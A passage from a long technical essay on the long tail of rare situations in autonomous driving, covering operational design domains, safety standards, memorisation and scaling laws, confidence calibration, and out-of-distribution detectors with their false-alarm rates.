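At one simulated test per second, the complete combinations of 20 attributes would take about 3 million years.

The count of 95 trillion combinations overstates the problem because many of them cannot occur and many others are harmless. But it also leaves out scenarios with several road users, continuous quantities such as speed, and the order of events. Covering a pair of values in one test is weak evidence about a neural network, which may detect a cyclist in one rainy scene and miss the same cyclist in another. The combinations also contain only listed values, so if the listed road users are car, lorry, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian, no combination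 includes a horse.

### From situations to pixels

Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Nearly all of them look like random noise. A camera on a road could record only a tiny fraction of them, but that fraction still contains far too many images to list. The phrase "wheelchair user crossing at night" alone covers an enormous number of these images.

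Abrecht and colleagues call the possibilities at this level practically infinite. They accept that the operational design domain (ODD) cannot be specified in such detail and recommend describing it in more general terms. A general description is usable, but a neural network can still produce different outputs for two images that fit the same entry equally well.

### A list goes out of date

Even a list that was complete at release would not stay complete. Electric scooters, for example, are missing from older datasets. Abrecht and colleagues also mention seasons, ageing sensors, changes in fashion and new technology. Developers can anticipate some of these changes, such as the return of winter, and schedule recordings for them, but they could not have recorded scooter riders before scooters came into use. Poddey and colleagues call such an environment an open context, meaning that it has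 more features and interactions than anyone can write down completely, and that new ones can appear suddenly after release.

Some changes are local and brief. Koopman, who draws on Pittsburgh for several of his examples, mentions streets closed for foot races, the first day of the school year, and students who run across a busy road because their lecture is about to start. A developer could add any of these to a list after hearing about it, but residents of each city could presumably name many more.

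### Situations outside the vocabulary

The combinations above never include a horse because the list of road users leaves horses out. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, whose two-planet universe appeared earlier, calls this kind of gap ontological uncertainty and distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds. An astronomer in that universe may know only the odds of finding a planet in a given region, which is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness within the model. The astronomer's estimates of those odds may also be inaccurate because they rest on too few observations, which is epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with more observations. Ontological uncertainty is the possibility that the model omits something, such as a third planet whose gravity would move the other two in ways the model cannot explain.

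In the paper, Gansch and Adee apply this to a camera system whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians. They add an "unknown" category to their safety analysis and assume that 60% of the objects the system meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. They also assume that the system reports nothing for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. (The published probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so a tenth of those cases is unaccounted for.) With these figures, the system reports nothing in about 11% of encounters, and 63% of those encounters involve unknown objects.

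The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If unknown objects made up 1% of encounters, they would account for only about 14% of the silent failures. Adding an "unknown" category is a reminder that the model may be incomplete, but the analyst still doesn't know how often unknown objects appear or what they are.

More data on cars and pedestrians would improve the estimates for cars and pedestrians, but the developers would still have no category for scooter riders. To fill such gaps, Gansch and Adee recommend studying the domain more thoroughly and then extending the model, and they expect to rely heavily on observation after release. They doubt that protective features inside the vehicle can help much with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know, but they also say that a vehicle needs such features to cope with unforeseen scenarios.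 These two claims are hard to reconcile fully, although a radar that detects a solid object without classifying it might protect against some things the designers never thought of.

### Testing with the same blind spots

An incomplete list does more damage if developers use it both to build the system and to test it. Suppose they assume every stop sign stands on a fixed pole. They train the network on fixed signs, write test cases for fixed signs, and the vehicle passes. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much worse than missing evidence, because the test appears to confirm a false assumption.

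Developers have to describe the purpose of the system, the context in which it will operate, and the system itself. None of these descriptions can be complete, and each depends on the other two. For example, people's expectations of a good driver are partly unspoken. They may know what a vehicle should do in a situation once someone describes it, but they cannot think of all the situations in advance. Developers therefore work from simplified models, and every simplification rests on assumptions.

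The simplifications also build on one another. If the first description of the context leaves out hand-held signs, the engineers who turn it into detailed requirements have no reason to add them, so a vehicle can fully meet its specification and still be dangerous. To repair the omission, the developers must return to the stage where it occurred and redo the later work.

Poddey and colleagues propose writing down each assumption, giving evidence for it, and monitoring it separately from the model that depends on it. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle could record every stop sign that moves or appears where the map shows none. These records would reveal hand-held signs, possibly before an accident, even if nobody had listed construction workers in advance. Monitoring would not help with an assumption that the developers never noticed they were making. If such an assumption is wrong in a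 dangerous way, they may discover it only through a serious accident, which they will not be able to explain with their existing model.

According to this theory, the context is infinitely complex, but much of that complexity may be irrelevant to driving, so the theory does not show that infinitely many features of the road matter for safety. Poddey and colleagues seek a system that has no unreasonable risk and tolerates some errors in its developers' assumptions, rather than a perfect system.

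### Can anyone enumerate the tail?

Koopman writes that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that they cannot catch them all. Abrecht and colleagues hold that there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the operational design domain (ODD). But in *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), who work at the automated driving company Mobileye, call the long tail "huge" but "enumerable" for anyone with the right semantic tools.

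Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that collecting more data is not enough. They calculate that, if situation types follow Zipf's law with β = 1.25, a network's error falls only as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of training examples. Cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would then require about 10^40 times as much data. They propose instead looking for kinds of situation that the network handles badly, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and naming each one. Developers can then find or generate many variations of each and train on those. Mobileye has a tool for this called Meteor.

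Anything that people can describe in words is mathematically enumerable, because a computer could print every possible description in order of length. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^30 sequences of exactly ten words, so such a list would be useless even if most of the nonsense were easy to remove. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua presumably mean, more practically, that a good tool can keep finding and naming important types of situation.

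That is plausible, but it isn't the same as listing rare situations in advance, because Meteor's search starts from the current network's failures on its training data. Meteor can generate new pictures of a situation it has named, but it needs a failure in the data to produce the name. In the earlier example of domain B, training on every type named from the first 100 encounters would remove only about 0.1% of the hazards, unless the network generalised from those types to the others.

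The claim is weaker still at the level of pixels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to minimise the error on the worst named scenario:

max over s of E[error on variations of s],

where s is a scenario, such as the fallen motorcyclist, and E is the average over its variations. The average makes the method robust to mislabelled images and odd single frames, which would otherwise dominate a search for the worst case. It can also hide failures. If the network misses the motorcyclist in 1% of the variations because of a pattern of light and texture that nobody has a word for, the average may look acceptable.

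Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat a reproducible error as a scenario that their tool can name, and set aside failures that do not recur across variations. This is a sensible way to choose training examples, since a network can learn little from a failure caused by one-off lighting conditions. But it is a poor way to estimate residual risk, because many different failures that cannot be named may together be as dangerous as one that can.

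Koopman's position holds up better in this comparison, partly because he claims less. He asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and says safety was never about catching all of them. He thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. Mobileye's argument does not refute that forecast, but a tool that finds and names failures faster could make it happen sooner.

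### When a list is unnecessary

A complete list would matter less if the network responded well to situations that were not on it. One of Mobileye's examples is an aeroplane on the road. A vehicle can stop for an aeroplane without recognising it, provided that it detects a large solid obstacle. Developers can therefore deal with aeroplanes, fallen trees and lost cargo together, even if they haven't thought of all three. A list of situations grouped by the response they require could be much shorter than a list of things that might appear.

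The same ability to generalise can cause a mistake with the construction worker. A network that has learned to stop at a sign, wait for any pedestrian and then proceed may do the same at the hand-held sign because the two scenes look so similar. The developers therefore need to list this situation separately, even though all its parts are familiar.

Strictly speaking, developers need to list only the types of situation that their network gets wrong. But they cannot know which types those are until they test the network, and they are least likely to test the types they have not thought of. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a network may handle any one unfamiliar input correctly, but an error becomes more likely as the network encounters more of them.

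### What standards ask for instead

Safety standards do not require a complete list of situations, but they deal with missing situations differently. Koopman and Widen (2024) compare several standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, is based on the implicit assumption that a vehicle will be safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. Under ISO 21448, the specification may have gaps, and developers are expected to look for them through repeated experiments. Koopman and Widen note, however, that this standard is still based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before release.

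The industry tends to identify hazards one at a time and reduce the risk of each until it is reasonable. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the net risk of the whole system. This is a serious weakness if the tail is long. In domain B, each type of hazard is rare enough to pass easily when assessed alone, even if a vehicle often meets a hazard of some type. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks together.

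UL 4600 also contains long lists of prompts that remind developers to consider exceptional features of the ODD. The developers then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The prompts can help a team remember hand-held signs, but ticking off every prompt does not show that the team has missed nothing else.

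Other standards help developers organise what they do know. ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, and ISO 34502 covers scenario-based safety evaluation. An ODD taxonomy arranges conditions such as road type and weather into agreed categories, so that a developer and a regulator can check the same entries. It also lets developers count coverage, as in the tables above, but only for conditions in the taxonomy. Abrecht and colleagues, whose list of safety concerns helped inspire ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, therefore ask for two arguments, one that uses the specification to set coverage goals for the data and one for why the unknown cases contribute little enough to the residual risk.

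A developer can also make the ODD smaller. Gansch and Adee recommend preventing uncertainty before trying to manage it, such as by restricting the ODD. Reducing six attributes from five values each to three cuts the number of combinations from 15,625 to 729. But restriction helps only with conditions that the developer can exclude. A motorway in dry daylight, for example, may still have a worker holding a stop sign. Koopman and Widen add that without a human driver, the vehicle must normally enforce the restriction, and must respond safely if a sudden event takes it outside the ODD.

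### "Reasonably foreseeable"

Lawyers and engineers often limit a developer's duty to what was reasonably foreseeable. ISO 21448, for example, applies this limit to misuse by people, so developers must consider likely ways of misusing a vehicle but not every conceivable one. For driving situations, the limit would mean that developers don't have to imagine every possible accident. People could still disagree about which situations it covers, because a situation can be foreseeable under one description and not under another.

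A developer can make almost any accident look unforeseeable by describing it in great detail. Koopman and Widen discuss a case in which another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, lost track of her, and then dragged her while pulling over. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. It is easy to foresee that a person may be under a vehicle that has just hit someone, even though the exact sequence would have been hard to predict. Koopman and Widen regard moving the vehicle without first locating the injured person as highly problematic.

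The situations developers can foresee also change over time. Scooter riders were hard to foresee before scooters appeared, but became impossible to overlook as scooters became common. Once an accident of a particular kind has been reported, other developers will find it much harder to claim that they could not have expected a similar one.

This question became more pressing on 24 June 2026, when a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation, which the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the global technical regulation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a duty to match a competent human driver by preventing fatal outcomes that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *New global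 rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, also gives the competent human driver as the standard but does not mention foreseeability.

The difference could matter for a rare case that the developers had no reason to expect but that an ordinary driver would have handled easily. Under a pure comparison with human drivers, the vehicle should have handled it too, but the manufacturer may have a defence if the duty covers only foreseeable events. It is still partly undecided how authorities will apply the rules. They were working on a guidance document, with a further draft due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

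The rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They do not rely on a fixed catalogue of tests. That seems reasonable if nobody can write a complete one, since a manufacturer could tune its vehicle to the published tests and learn nothing about the situations left out. Much then depends on how critically the authorities read the safety case.

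Developers only have to anticipate foreseeable situations, but whether a situation is foreseeable does not affect how often it occurs. Under ISO 21448, an event that nobody could reasonably have listed in advance still counts towards the residual risk.

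## What a network does with inputs it has rarely or never seen

A situation that nobody listed adds to the residual risk only if the vehicle handles it badly. That depends largely on what its network learned from the few similar examples, if any, in the training data. A single example is sometimes enough, but learning a situation can also take far more training data than encountering it once. A vehicle whose network has not learned the situation at all might still respond safely if warned that the input is unfamiliar.

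### Learning from a single example

Textbooks traditionally treat memorisation as a fault. A model that fits every oddity and every wrong label in its training data should do worse on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that long-tailed data can make memorisation necessary. He measures how far a training method memorises example i in a dataset S as

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training on S] − Pr[correct on i after training on S without i].

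A value near 1 means that the network gets an example right only because it trained on that example. For instance, a dataset might contain one picture of a construction worker holding a stop sign. If the network would treat the sign as fixed without training on this picture, it has to memorise the picture to get it right.

Feldman divides the data into subpopulations, which correspond roughly to situation types. In a sample of n examples from a long-tailed distribution, some types appear exactly once. The number of these types is N₁ in the Good-Turing estimate. Some of them have a frequency of about 1/n, so they will probably turn up again in a similar amount of driving, and the network benefits from learning them. Others are so much rarer that learning them has almost no benefit. One example is not enough to tell the two kinds apart. A training method that ignores every type seen only once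 therefore also misses the types worth learning, which together make up a significant share of the probability in a long-tailed distribution.

Feldman's main result puts a price on this loss:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the network gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in the sample. In his example, 50,000 types have frequencies proportional to 1/i, where i is the type's rank, and the sample contains 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a network that fails to fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

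By the Good-Turing estimate, unseen types account for about 17% of the probability, and a guess among ten equally common classes is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best possible method is wrong about 15% of the time. Memorisation can recover the 7 points, but only new data or knowledge from elsewhere can reduce the 15%.

The result implies that limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy. Privacy-preserving training limits it deliberately, and Feldman cites an experiment in which such training lowered accuracy on one image benchmark from 92.8% to 82.7%. He argues that compressing a model has a similar effect, and that the loss of accuracy can be much greater for uncommon subgroups. A developer who shrinks a network to fit a vehicle's computer could therefore lose accuracy on many rare types of input while the average barely changes.

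Feldman assumes that a network that gets one example right is more likely to get others of the same type right. He shows this for some simple learning methods and considers it likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. The assumption is doubtful for a type as varied as "construction worker with a stop sign", because one picture taken at noon may not help the network much at dusk. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that a network can combine rare features it has memorised separately. That would help with many new combinations of familiar things, but not with those that require a response neither part would suggest.

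### When one example is not enough

Feldman asks what the best possible learning method could do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, ask what the usual training procedure does when many of the labels are ambiguous, and they reach a much gloomier answer. Their essay contains the derivation behind the slow rate of n^(−0.1) that they use to argue against relying on more data. It runs as follows:

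1. In their synthetic data, 90% of the examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers, and a coin toss decides which answer becomes the label. This imitates a human driver who could safely have merged left or right, but whose recording shows only one choice. The other 10% of the examples belong to many rare types, each with a single correct answer, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law.
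2. The training procedure goes through the examples one at a time and adjusts the network's weights slightly after each. A rare type with probability p appears about pT times in T steps. Each appearance pushes the relevant weights in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT.
3. The coin-toss labels push the weights back and forth at random. Random pushes partly cancel out, so their total grows only as √T. In a problem with d dimensions, about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for a given rare type. The noise therefore grows as √(T/d).
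4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td). The network learns the type reliably once this ratio reaches some constant, which takes about T = 1/(dp²) steps. A type that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many.
5. Under Zipf's law, if the types beyond a given rank have a combined probability of ε, the type at that rank has a probability proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting this into the previous step gives an error that falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

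The missing mass, which is the probability of situations not yet seen, falls as n^(−(β−1)/β). The error from learning falls with half that exponent, so if reducing the missing mass by some factor takes k times as much data, reducing the error by the same factor takes k² times as much.

| β | Data for a tenfold cut in the probability of unseen types | Data for a tenfold cut in the error |
|---|---|---|
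| 2 | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 1 million times as much |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

There are several reasons to doubt that the table applies to real vehicles. If it did, collecting more ordinary driving data would barely help with rare situations.

The number of steps needed to learn a rare type depends heavily on the number of dimensions, d. If a type makes up one example in a million, the network takes about a million steps to see it once. With d = 1,000, the formula gives about a billion steps to learn it. With d = 1,000,000, the formula gives a million steps, so the noise adds no delay. The noise matters only for types with a probability below about 1/d. The essay gives no estimate of d for a real driving network.

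The derivation also seems to have a gap at step 3. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a network with one hidden layer could solve their problem perfectly, and they give its weights. In that network, the hidden units for the rare types are off whenever the input is the common example. Such a unit receives no update while it is off, so the coin-toss labels could no longer disturb it. The noise can therefore accumulate only earlier in training, before the units have specialised, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show how long that phase lasts.

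Ambiguous labels are also more common in some tasks than others. A driver often has several good options, so the argument suits end-to-end networks, which learn to imitate a driver's choices directly from sensor data. The noise would be smaller for a perception network, because a question such as whether a picture contains a stop sign usually has one correct answer. Feldman's more hopeful account may fit perception networks better.

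The essay reports no experiment, not even on the synthetic data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do worse because the noise compounds from layer to layer. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since the essay ends by recommending Mobileye's Meteor tool. These limitations do not invalidate the derivation as an account of how ambiguity can drown out a rare signal, but the exponent 0.1 comes from a model with β set to 1.25, and nobody has measured it on a vehicle.

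### Measured exponents

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do offer one piece of outside evidence. They attribute an exponent below 0.1 for large language models to "the Chinchilla law", and calculate that a hundredfold cut in error would take 10^20 times as much data. Chinchilla is a language model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced along with the formula

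L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

L is the model's average loss when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponent for data is 0.28, well above 0.1. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), reported the small exponents: 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computing power. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua appear to have credited the wrong paper. With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold cut would take about 14 million times as much data, far less than 10^20 times.

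The two papers also fit different formulas. Kaplan and colleagues model the whole loss as a power law that approaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues include a floor of 1.69 for the unpredictability of text itself. On their curve, the total loss of a very large model trained on 10 billion tokens falls with a local exponent of about 0.08, while the part that more data can remove falls with an exponent of 0.28. A small exponent can therefore mean that most of the remaining loss isn't error, so 0.28 is the fairer comparison for an error rate. That figure is imprecise, however, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, finds that the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not adequately describe the data reconstructed from their paper.

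A power law in the loss does not prove that a heavy tail caused it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes it as a popular suggestion that these curves come from power laws already in the data, such as Zipf's law for words, but also points to correlations and hierarchical structure in the data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two other properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and they report a close match with language models they trained on two collections of text.

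Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured a scaling exponent on driving data in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simple end-to-end network to predict the vehicle's path over the next three seconds, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries. As the training data grew, the distance between the predicted final position and the human driver's actual one fell towards a floor with an exponent of about 0.4, much faster than Mobileye's model would suggest.

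The floor makes their result less encouraging than the exponent alone suggests. On their fitted curve, the error at 8,192 hours is already so close to the floor that unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7%. They estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5% improvement about 273,000. Their forecasts also tended to be optimistic. For example, a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would achieve an accuracy that took 8,192.

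A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data. This counts against the conjecture that the tail causes more trouble for more complex networks, although the result is for average error, not rare cases. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) also reports a power law for driving when data, model size and computing power grow together, with a bend that may indicate a floor.

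An average of this kind can almost completely hide errors in the tail. In the data of Naumann and colleagues, the vehicle keeps to its lane in 91.8% of the examples and changes lanes in 3%. The error fell more slowly for lane changes, with an exponent of 0.35 compared with 0.41 for lane keeping. The direction of the difference fits the theory, but lane changes are far too common to represent the tail. The average also failed to predict how well the network drove. In two simulated motorway scenarios, the distance driven before the vehicle left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at around 1 kilometre, while the prediction error continued to fall.

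According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier work by Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding randomly chosen ones. Developers can also get more out of each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) notes that Zheng and colleagues trained only on the driver's actions, which are a sparse signal. It adds a task in which the network learns to model the world around the vehicle. The recording supplies the answers for that task, so training no longer depends only on a driver's arbitrary choice between two good options.

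### Knowledge from outside the driving data

The probability p in Mobileye's derivation is the frequency of a type in the training data, which may differ from its frequency on the road. A fleet may never record a horse on a motorway, but the web contains a great many pictures of horses. A vision-language model learns from such pictures and their captions, so a developer who builds on one starts with a network that has already learned what horses look like. In terms of Feldman's example, this makes some of the otherwise unavoidable 15% error avoidable.

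There is good evidence that some of this knowledge carries over to roads. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, to pick out strange objects in street scenes without further training. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds similar knowledge to an existing detector, which then finds many more of the objects in a benchmark of lost cargo and other obstacles. Kaplan and colleagues observed something comparable in language. As their models improved on the kind of text they were trained on, they improved about equally on other kinds, though they remained worse on those by a roughly constant amount.

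This is probably the strongest objection to treating the tail of the driving data as the limit of what a network can learn, but it has limits. Most pictures on the web come from ordinary cameras, so they give little direct help to a network that processes radar or laser points. They show what a horse looks like, but not what a vehicle should do when one trots towards it. The construction worker's sign also remains a problem, since recognising its parts is not enough. Gaps in the data are also harder to identify, because a developer can count situation types in a fleet's own recordings but would struggle to do so for billions of captioned pictures that somebody else collected.

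### Why confidence scores can mislead

A network that cannot handle an input might at least produce a low confidence score for it. Most classifiers calculate a raw score z for each class and convert these into percentages with the softmax function:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The softmax percentages always add up to 100% across the K classes on the list. Abrecht and colleagues call this a "closed world" assumption, and conclude that the values do not give the probability that a prediction is correct. Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and bicycle, and the camera sees a horse. If the raw scores are 1, 5 and 0, the confidence in "pedestrian" is about 98%. If they are −9, −5 and −10, it is still about 98%, because softmax uses only the differences between the scores. The second set might reflect very weak evidence for all three classes, but the percentages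 do not show this.

Confidence doesn't necessarily fall as inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common kind of network, which combines linear steps with units that output zero for negative values. If someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number t, the network eventually behaves like a single linear function:

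f(tx) = t·Vx + a,

where V and a are constant. The gaps between the raw scores then almost always grow in proportion to t, and the softmax confidence in one class approaches 100%. The further the input is from anything in the training data, the higher the confidence.

This theorem is easy to over-apply. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that real inputs have limits, so confidence can't rise indefinitely. No pixel can be brighter than the camera's maximum, and a photograph of a horse is also quite close to other street photographs. The theorem shows only that nothing in a network's structure rules out high confidence about the horse, which doesn't mean the network will be confident.

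Two methods address inputs that are extremely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues add a training step that lowers confidence on such inputs, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates all the others far from the training data. Unusual road users are a harder problem because they are not far from the training data in this sense.

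### Estimating uncertainty

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to neural networks. Fog that half hides a pedestrian causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a lack of scooter riders in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty.

A network can learn to output an estimate of its aleatoric uncertainty along with each prediction. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers usually compare several versions of the network. In an ensemble, they train several networks separately and measure how much the outputs disagree. In Monte Carlo dropout, they run one network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random. The versions should disagree more when the training data left the answer open than when the data clearly determined it.

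Agreement among the networks in an ensemble is weak evidence that they are right when they all learned from the same data. Five networks trained without scooters may all label a scooter rider as a pedestrian with high confidence, and the ensemble then shows little uncertainty. Abrecht and colleagues note more generally that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is itself a network output and has the same difficulty generalising as any other.

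Developers often check whether such estimates are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. If 9,900 out of 10,000 such predictions are correct, the network is perfectly calibrated on this set, but the 100 errors could include all 50 of the scooter riders. Abrecht and colleagues add that calibration gets worse for inputs unlike the training data. Sicking and colleagues therefore recommend choosing test data that move from familiar inputs to unfamiliar or dangerous ones, and looking at the worst estimates as well as the average.

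Some of the missing information can come from outside the network. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a system for automated valet parking that also takes account of rain, fog, lighting and speed. A hazard analysis identifies which conditions matter, and a probabilistic model combines their current values with the uncertainty in the data and the network. The system can warn of fog even when the object detector's scores look normal. But it can respond only to conditions included in the hazard analysis, and any such list has gaps.

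### From an image to an alarm

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, built one on top of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. They added a second output that reconstructs the original image from the network's internal representation of it. They trained this part on 2,392 synthetic images of streets at dawn, assuming it would reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is calculated from the difference between the original image and the reconstruction.

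They then tested the detector on other dawn scenes and on scenes with night, fog, rain, snow and other conditions. Dawn images mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels, where a higher number means a better copy, and images from the other conditions mostly scored between 13 and 20. A single image scoring between 18 and 20 could belong to either group, but averaging the score over 50 images separated the groups perfectly.

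That took 10 seconds at five images per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. This delay is acceptable for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but too long for detecting a horse. The perfect separation also applies only to the chosen conditions, all in synthetic images from one source.

The score also did not measure how well the network was working. Among the unfamiliar images, the network tended to label pixels slightly less accurately in those with better copies. An alarm for unfamiliarity is therefore at best an indirect warning of danger.

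### Current results on road anomalies

To detect individual objects, researchers score each pixel instead of the whole image. They usually report the false-positive rate and average precision. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Average precision is high if most of the flagged pixels are anomalous over a range of thresholds.

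*OoDDINO* (2025) compares several methods on Fishyscapes, a benchmark with two parts. Static contains street images into which researchers inserted foreign objects, and Lost & Found contains images of real obstacles on the road.

| Method | Static: false positives | Static: average precision | Lost & Found: false positives | Lost & Found: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score (2017) | 23.31% | 26.77% | 10.36% | 40.34% |
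| PEBAL (2022) | 1.52% | 92.08% | 4.76% | 58.81% |
| RPL (2023) | 0.85% | 92.46% | 2.52% | 70.61% |
| *OoDDINO* | 0.27% | 95.26% | 0.06% | 93.12% |

The newest methods are far better than softmax confidence alone, though the figures in the last row come from that method's developers. The two vision-language methods from 2026 also perform well. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment* raises average precision on Lost & Found from 46.0% to 69.5% over the detector it builds on, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% on Static. The CLIP-based method reaches 75.01% on Lost & Found and has a false-positive rate of 2.89% on another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. These scores are lower than those of *OoDDINO*, but they show that a detector can gain a lot from knowledge that did not come from driving.

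In two-million-pixel images, a false-positive rate of 0.06% amounts to an average of 1,200 pixels per image. The same rate could come from one imaginary object in every image or from a few large ones in a small number of images. Large objects contain most of the anomalous pixels, so a detector could catch 95% of those pixels and still miss many small objects completely.

### False alarms per hour

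For a vehicle, the useful measure is how often an alarm interrupts the drive. Suppose a camera takes 10 images per second, or 36,000 per hour, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones, or 36 per hour. These errors are likely to come in runs, since a shadow that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again a tenth of a second later. If each run lasts one second, or 10 images, the vehicle has 3.6 false alarms per hour.

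In domains A and B, a vehicle met one hazard per 100,000 miles, or about one per 3,300 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. The detector would raise about 12,000 false alarms in that time. Even if it caught 95% of the hazards, only about one alarm in 12,600 would be real, so a vehicle that braked hard at every alarm would cause more danger than it prevented.

To get down to one false alarm in 100 hours, the detector could wrongly flag only one image in 360,000. A stricter threshold would help, but the detector would then miss more real hazards. Averaging over 10 seconds, as Sämann and Gross did, leaves 360 decisions per hour. The same 0.1% error rate then gives one false alarm about every three hours, but warnings of real hazards often come too late.

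These figures leave out correct alarms about novelties that the vehicle could pass safely, such as a carnival float or a car with an odd paint job, and a good detector would raise many of these.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the vehicle's response. Slowing down slightly does less harm than an emergency stop, and calling a remote operator may do even less if the vehicle can wait. The same detector can also be useful offline, where reviewers looking for rare cases would have to watch about 3.3 hours of flagged clips for each hazard instead of 3,300 hours of ordinary driving.

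### Misses that nobody can count

False alarms are fairly easy to measure because a fleet produces a lot of ordinary driving. Misses are much harder to measure because researchers need a test set of unfamiliar inputs, and it can include only things that somebody thought of, or found and labelled. A detector that catches 95% of the inputs in that set may catch 99% or 10% of the unfamiliar inputs outside it.

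The benchmarks also define "unfamiliar" narrowly. According to the dataset survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, one of the SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets, fall outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street images. A construction worker holding a stop sign wouldn't count as an anomaly, because "person" and "traffic sign" are both Cityscapes classes. A detector could therefore score perfectly on such a benchmark and never respond to familiar objects in a dangerous new combination.

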